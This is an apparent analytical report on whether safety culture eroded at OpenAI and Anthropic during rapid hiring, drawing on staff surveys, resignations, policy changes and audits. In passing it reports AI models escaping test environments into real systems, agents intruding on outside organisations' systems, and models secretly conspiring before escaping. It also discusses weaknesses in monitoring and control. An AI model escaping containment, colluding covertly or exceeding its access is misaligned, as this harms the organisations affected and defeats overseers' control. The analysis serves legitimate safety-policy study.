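The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is much larger. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, Field's safety researchers averaged 1.57, two points below industry. The direction of the gap is unsurprising, but its size is uncertain because there were probably only seven safety researchers, and most came through a fellowship for people already interested in AI safety.

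The difference between safety researchers' and industry workers' answers matters for companies like Anthropic, whose early staff came largely from the safety community. Suppose half of a company's employees answer like Field's safety researchers and half like the industry group, for an average of 2.57. If the company then grows until safety people make up only a tenth of its staff, the average rises to 3.37, past the midpoint of the scale, even if nobody changes their mind. A company could lose much of its founders' outlook this way while surveys of the whole field showed no change.

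### Practitioners and the public

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared answers given in 2025 by 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI with those of 212 members of the public. Among the practitioners, 46% thought AI's present effect on society was negative, and 51% expected its future effect to be negative. Among the public, the figures were 83% and 77%.

In 2024, only 9% of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' University College London survey said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The gap between that figure and Loakman and Lin's 46% doesn't establish that concern rose, because the two surveys asked different questions and recruited people differently. Only a repeated question can show a trend. Loakman and Lin found people through university email lists, social media and industry contacts, so nobody can calculate a response rate. With 76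 practitioners, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points even if the sample was otherwise perfect.

Loakman and Lin asked one question about conduct. Among practitioners who used AI tools at work, 55% did so without their employer's endorsement or recommendation, and another 22% used some unendorsed tools. The figures for the public were 43% and 7%. Using a tool without endorsement doesn't necessarily break a rule, and many universities may have no list of approved tools. Still, practitioners, who know more about AI, were apparently less inclined than the public to wait for permission, perhaps because they trusted their own judgement. Experienced workers in other fields have skipped checks for similar reasons.

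The researchers combined academia and industry in their results and did not break the answers down by age, because the sample was too uneven.

### Signs of rising concern

Questions about the speed of development give the clearest hint of a change. When AI Impacts asked respondents in 2023 what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower than the current pace and 38% chose faster. In 2024, according to Tech Brew, four in ten of the University College London respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

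The results suggest growing caution, but each survey used different wording and different people. Rejecting development "as quickly as possible" is a much weaker position than wanting it to stop. The leading systems were also far more capable in 2026 than in 2023, so the same person could support the pace of frontier development in 2023 and oppose it in 2026 without having become more cautious.

The public has moved to a similar position. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The article mentions calls from industry leaders for a slower pace, and several recent incidents in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. AI workers follow the same news more closely than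 most people. If their concern has also risen, the most likely cause is a period effect that has little to do with who joined the field.

Such a rise could easily hide dilution, as in the example of the growing company whose average did not move. When the frightening news stops, the veterans' scores may fall back, and the recruits' lower scores will then show in the average.

People also sometimes treat open letters as evidence of what employees think. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, has 1,171 signatories at frontier AI companies, but the number of signatures does not measure what proportion of staff agree.

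The surveys show no erosion of safety norms among published researchers. Support for safety research rose before 2019 and held steady until at least 2023, with some signs of greater concern since then. This is fairly good evidence against the claim that the whole research field has become complacent, but much weaker evidence about the people companies hired during the boom.

### The missing newcomers

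None of these surveys reports recent entrants' answers separately. AI Impacts and the University College London team both found participants through their publications, which take time to write, so neither could usually invite people until they had been in the field for a year or more. At least 94% of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had joined since late 2023, so the University College London team could have reached those employees only through work they had published elsewhere.

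Surveys of students come closer to measuring the attitudes people hold before they start work. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites one from 2024 in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters, the figure was 70%. The difference would give the selection view some support if future AI workers resembled those undergraduates, but most of the undergraduates will never work in AI, and the two surveys took place a year apart.

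A company can reach its new employees much more easily than an outside researcher can. In October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compared August polls of its own employees and the American public. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, versus 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

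These expectations about capability could accompany either caution or impatience. In the University College London survey, 5% of researchers who thought human-level AI inevitable worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. The first group was also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The high expectations of Anthropic's staff therefore do not show whether the staff would support a delay.

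By August, most of Anthropic's staff had probably been there for less than a year, so the company was already surveying mainly newcomers. It could repeat the survey using questions researchers have long used to measure safety climate, such as whether managers would postpone a launch if the people testing a model asked for more time. Publishing the answers by start date, both for the teams that train and release models and for the whole company, would show whether recent recruits answer differently from longer-serving staff.

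## What has happened to safety practice inside growing AI companies

Without such surveys, outsiders have to judge safety practice at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly from what former employees say and what the companies announce. Both kinds of evidence are biased. If a company with 4,000 staff loses 15% of them a year, 600 people leave, and perhaps a handful say publicly that they left over safety. The rest may have had no complaint, or they may have kept quiet to protect their shares or their next job. Companies also prefer announcing new precautions to announcing lapses.

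| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | | Publishes a policy with a promise to pause if its safeguards fall behind |
| May 2024 | Both leaders of a safety team resign, and a dispute over exit agreements begins | |
| May 2025 | | Turns on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse |
| July 2025 | Calvin French-Owen describes the company's growth | |
| February 2026 | Closes its Mission Alignment team | Drops the promise to pause |
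| Summer 2026 | Announces that its models broke into outside systems | Makes a similar announcement |
| September 2026 | Pauses work on its most capable models | Jacob Coxon resigns |
| October 2026 | David Robinson explains why he resigned | METR criticises its risk report |
| November 2026 | Publishes new safety rules | Former staff say its safety culture was hard to keep |
| December 2026 | Agrees to hire an outside auditor | Agrees to hire an outside auditor |

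### OpenAI's early disputes

OpenAI's first split over safety came before the hiring boom. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and didn't trust those leaders with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. A large share of OpenAI's staff may have been new even then, since small companies can grow quickly, but the founders' complaint was about its leaders.

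In 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within a day of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and promised to do it. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its work to other researchers.

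By this account, Leike's superiors overruled him, and new hires had little to do with it. He soon joined Anthropic, so OpenAI lost someone who held the safety norm, but he stayed in the field.

Other safety staff left too. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the company's staff working on the safety of future human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Losing nearly half within months is far worse than the roughly 18% a year that SignalFire's retention figure implies for the whole company. The loss resembles what happened at the Silicon Valley firms that abandoned their founders' model and then lost their long-serving staff. But the numbers are one person's estimate, and Kokotajlo had resigned because he had lost confidence in the company.

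Kokotajlo had also refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Altman said that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

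Under the clause, people could lose their vested shares for objecting, even after they had left. People who resigned before May 2024 may have kept quiet because of it, so the growing number of public complaints since then does not by itself show that safety practice got worse.

### A company that tripled in a year

Calvin French-Owen, who worked at OpenAI during its fastest growth, writes in *Reflections on OpenAI* that "everything breaks" at that speed, including communication, reporting lines and hiring. Engineers started projects without asking permission, and at one point the company had three or four rival prototypes of its coding tool, Codex. Nobody enforced a common coding style, and automatic tests on new code failed more often than an outsider might expect. He concluded that a company needs more built-in safeguards as it adds programmers. This is an argument for formalisation, although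 he was writing about software quality and not AI risk.

He also noticed that the longer employees had been there, the more they tended to see OpenAI as a research laboratory or a non-profit working for the public good. Both dilution and selection would produce this pattern. His observation is about the closest available substitute for a survey comparing employees' views by start date, but it is still one engineer's impression.

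The launch of Codex fits the pressure view better. French-Owen's team built the product in seven weeks, working most nights until 11 or midnight, and five members stayed up until 4 a.m. before the launch. He describes the team as senior, so inexperience does not explain the pace. He was proud of the sprint and reports no safety lapse. He thought critics underestimated how many people at OpenAI worked on safety. However, he saw more attention to practical risks such as abuse and self-harm than to AI systems seeking power.

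French-Owen's account suggests that veterans also leave because growth changes their jobs, not only because recruits outnumber them or superiors overrule them. Nearly every leader was doing a very different job from two or three years earlier, and he attributed about 70% of leaders' departures to that alone. But he left on friendly terms after a year in product engineering, and may have seen little of the more serious disputes.

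Platformer reported that in February 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, which it had created in September 2024 to explain the company's mission to staff and the public. The team's six or seven members moved to other teams, and OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. The closure is weak evidence of erosion. A company worried about growth diluting its norms would presumably want more people doing this work, but seven people could hardly have taught thousands of recruits, and others may have taken the work over.

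### OpenAI's failures and pauses in 2026

OpenAI's most serious known failures involved models that can work on a task for a long time. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a limited internal trial of one such model revealed failures that the usual tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, then wrote new tests and added monitoring. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

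More pauses followed at OpenAI, which stopped some of its training for two weeks in August. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that the company had let its models secretly conspire with one another before they escaped. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. At about the same time, it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had failed its safety tests.

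These decisions are evidence that OpenAI's safety norms had not collapsed. OpenAI gave up a release, whereas NASA's managers imposed a constraint on shuttle launches in 1985 and then waived it six times. But OpenAI had already stopped some of its work in July and August, so its first repairs were evidently not enough.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in The Atlantic in early October. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", but that the stakes of its inevitable failures were growing with the technology's capabilities (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*). He called his former colleagues smart and well-meaning, but objected that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care (passages in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits,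 urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

Robinson's charge supports the pressure view, but if OpenAI has always worked by trial and error, its norms may not have eroded. The same habits may have become more dangerous as the models improved. Robinson also argued that AI companies do not know how to run things as nuclear plants do, but that other people do. If he is right, a growing company could improve its safety practices by hiring them.

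A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. In November, OpenAI (2026) gave more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It has introduced safety cases, in which staff must argue with evidence that a system is safe. It also reviews each model before employees can use it and again before release.

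Like the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, these rules came after the failures. So far only OpenAI has described how they work, and nobody outside the company can tell whether a reviewer would hold back a model while a rival was about to release a better one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cancelling a launch is better evidence than a statement like this, because it requires the company to give something up.

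### How Anthropic recruits and teaches

Anthropic's founders tried to choose people who shared their concerns. Ivan Vendrov, who joined an office of about 40 people in late 2022, recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that a recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the co-founders had. He agreed, unsure whether the job depended on it. Such a pledge tests motives better than the company's later interview question about its share price, because someone with $9 million of shares would have to give away $6 million to keep it.

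Even then, the staff had different motives. When somebody said at lunch that they were all there because they worried about AI causing extinction, a colleague replied that some of them just wanted to build cool things. The company was already pursuing commercial work that Vendrov considered boring, such as automating customer support, to pay for larger models. He wrote little down at the time and warns that he remembers the emotional moments best. But if he is right, mixed motives and commercial pressure existed before the recruits of the boom years arrived.

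People from the AI safety community were still joining AI companies in late 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains his move that November from a major funder of safety research to a job helping to design Claude's character.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* that Amodei says he spends between a third and 40% of his time on company culture. Twice a month he speaks to staff for an hour about products, geopolitics and the AI industry, and answers their questions. Unlike mentoring, these talks do not become harder to provide as the company grows, but they probably cannot teach a new employee when to distrust a test result.

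It also makes the norm depend heavily on one person. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post article, attributes many of the staff's shared beliefs to Amodei's talks and memos. If he lowered the standard, thousands of people could hear the new one within two weeks.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, thinks these efforts have partly worked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he credits the company with building a safety culture that is relatively strong but still inadequate.

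### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. In the original version, the company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic now publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It must also report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

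Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, explained the change by telling TIME that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave more weight to other problems: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

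In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, put the old policy's design flaws first among his reasons for it. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, so a single release by a rival is unlikely to have caused it. He thought the promise to pause was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If staff had decided that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to stop or slow down, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to decide that models had not crossed them, though he did not think anyone had made an unreasonable decision.

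This is a serious objection to formalisation, because people may be less honest about whether a rule applies when the penalty is severe. But the penalty was severe mainly because rivals would have kept going. Removing it makes it easier to answer honestly, but the answer no longer stops anything. NASA did something similar when it waived its backup requirement for the booster joint. Anthropic at least changed its rule openly and, by its own account, before any model had reached the higher levels.

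Karnofsky also provides some of the best evidence that written rules can help during rapid growth. To stop people from tricking Claude into helping with biological weapons, Anthropic needed work from many departments, whose staff had other priorities and their own ideas about what was dangerous. He believes they cooperated because the policy made clear that the company's leaders had publicly committed to the goal. When someone later proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report.

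Amodei and the board, not recruits from the hiring boom, unanimously approved this decision. Karnofsky had worked full-time at Anthropic for only 13 months, but in 2023 he had helped the research group METR develop the idea of such policies. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. A count of newcomers would be a poor measure of his influence or his commitment to safety.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that safety promises from AI companies are worthless. Karnofsky answers that the policy had always allowed revision if rivals did not make similar commitments, though he accepts that Anthropic had given the impression of binding itself. He also predicted that no frontier AI company would pause or slow significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's pauses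 later that year are weak evidence against his prediction, since they lasted days or weeks and followed actual failures.

Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by 26 May. The policy had then changed four times in about three months, so a changing workforce did not have a stable standard to follow.

### Resignations and complaints at Anthropic

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

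Coxon described pressure to race. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected that a company under such pressure would cut corners, so his warning was mostly a prediction about Anthropic. He still held shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, though he criticised both companies. The selection view fits his case poorly, because a recruit who cared mainly about money would have waited two months. Dilution does not explain it either, since it predicts that newcomers will fail to notice a norm rather than resign over it.

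Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Anthropic seems to still tolerate open disagreement, since a senior employee could say this in public. Hubinger's answer also shows that people can be very worried about a danger and still continue the work that may cause it.

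The most direct testimony for dilution comes from three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic, who told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. They may be right, but five unnamed people are a tiny sample, and Anthropic's competition, revenue and share price grew along with its staff, so hiring may not have been the cause. The company's spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of AI systems "that put safety and humans at the center".

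Growth may also have weakened an outside check on Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to cause a fatal disaster. That opinion would probably have troubled Anthropic's early staff, who mostly came from the AI safety community. Recruits from software companies who have no friends in that community have less reason to care what its members think.

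### What METR found

The outside review that accompanied Anthropic's new policy is better evidence than resignations, because the reviewers saw information that was not public. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

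METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic seems to have been relying on the limits of its models' abilities, which will protect it less as the models become more capable.

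METR's findings do not show whether Anthropic's practice had become worse, because there was no comparable review from 2023. They also do not show whether new recruits or deadlines caused the weaknesses. They do support formalisation, because Anthropic had to write down its case before anyone could criticise it. The policy revision that removed the promise to pause also made regular risk reports compulsory.

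### Who made the decisions

This table compares the events with the four views:

| Event | Who made the main decision | What came before | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike's resignation | OpenAI's leaders, who set priorities | Fast growth and product launches | Pressure |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Its leaders and lawyers | Unclear | Pressure from leaders |
| The rush to launch Codex | A senior team and its managers | A boom in coding tools | Pressure |
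| Anthropic's policy change | Its chief executive and board | Rivals' progress and a year of internal argument | Pressure |
| OpenAI's 2026 safety rules | Its leaders | Failures in testing and containment | Formalisation |
| Coxon's resignation | A recent recruit | Racing between companies | Pressure |
| Anthropic's trouble keeping its culture | Nobody in particular | Fast growth | Dilution or selection |

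Pressure appears most often, partly because resignations and policy changes are events that reporters can date. Nobody announces that recruits have stopped repeating a test, so gradual dilution would hardly show up in a table like this even if it were causing most of the damage. Pressure may also be partly a result of growth, since a company that has hired thousands of people needs a lot of revenue to pay them.

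There is little sign that investors demanded any of these changes. Before Anthropic's share sale, some of its investors complained that Amodei would not listen even to experienced technology executives, and one thought he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. The complaints appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in The Information. Public shareholders may be harder to ignore. Critics quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) said the listing would test the company's commitment to putting safety ahead of commercial success.

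### Protests and outside audits

Staff protests in 2026 suggest that at least some safety norms survived the hiring boom. Anthropic refused that year to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to refuse too. Google later signed a deal with the Pentagon, which surprised and angered some of its staff, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

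In 2019, before the boom, large majorities of AI researchers opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, so the protesters were defending a view that was already common. But they were a minority of their companies' staff, and objecting to a military contract is different from testing a model carefully. Google's leaders signed their deal despite the opposition, as the pressure view would predict, so a norm can remain popular among employees while losing its influence over what the company does.

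Outside inspection could make such norms harder to ignore. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements part of a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September, which Fortune described as a promise by the companies to police themselves.

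An auditor may notice a lapse that employees now see as normal, or that recruits never learned to recognise. But the nuclear industry's inspectors at INPO had the backing of a regulator and insurers. The AI companies' commitments are voluntary, and each company will hire its own auditor. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors may start work before they have an agreed standard to check against.
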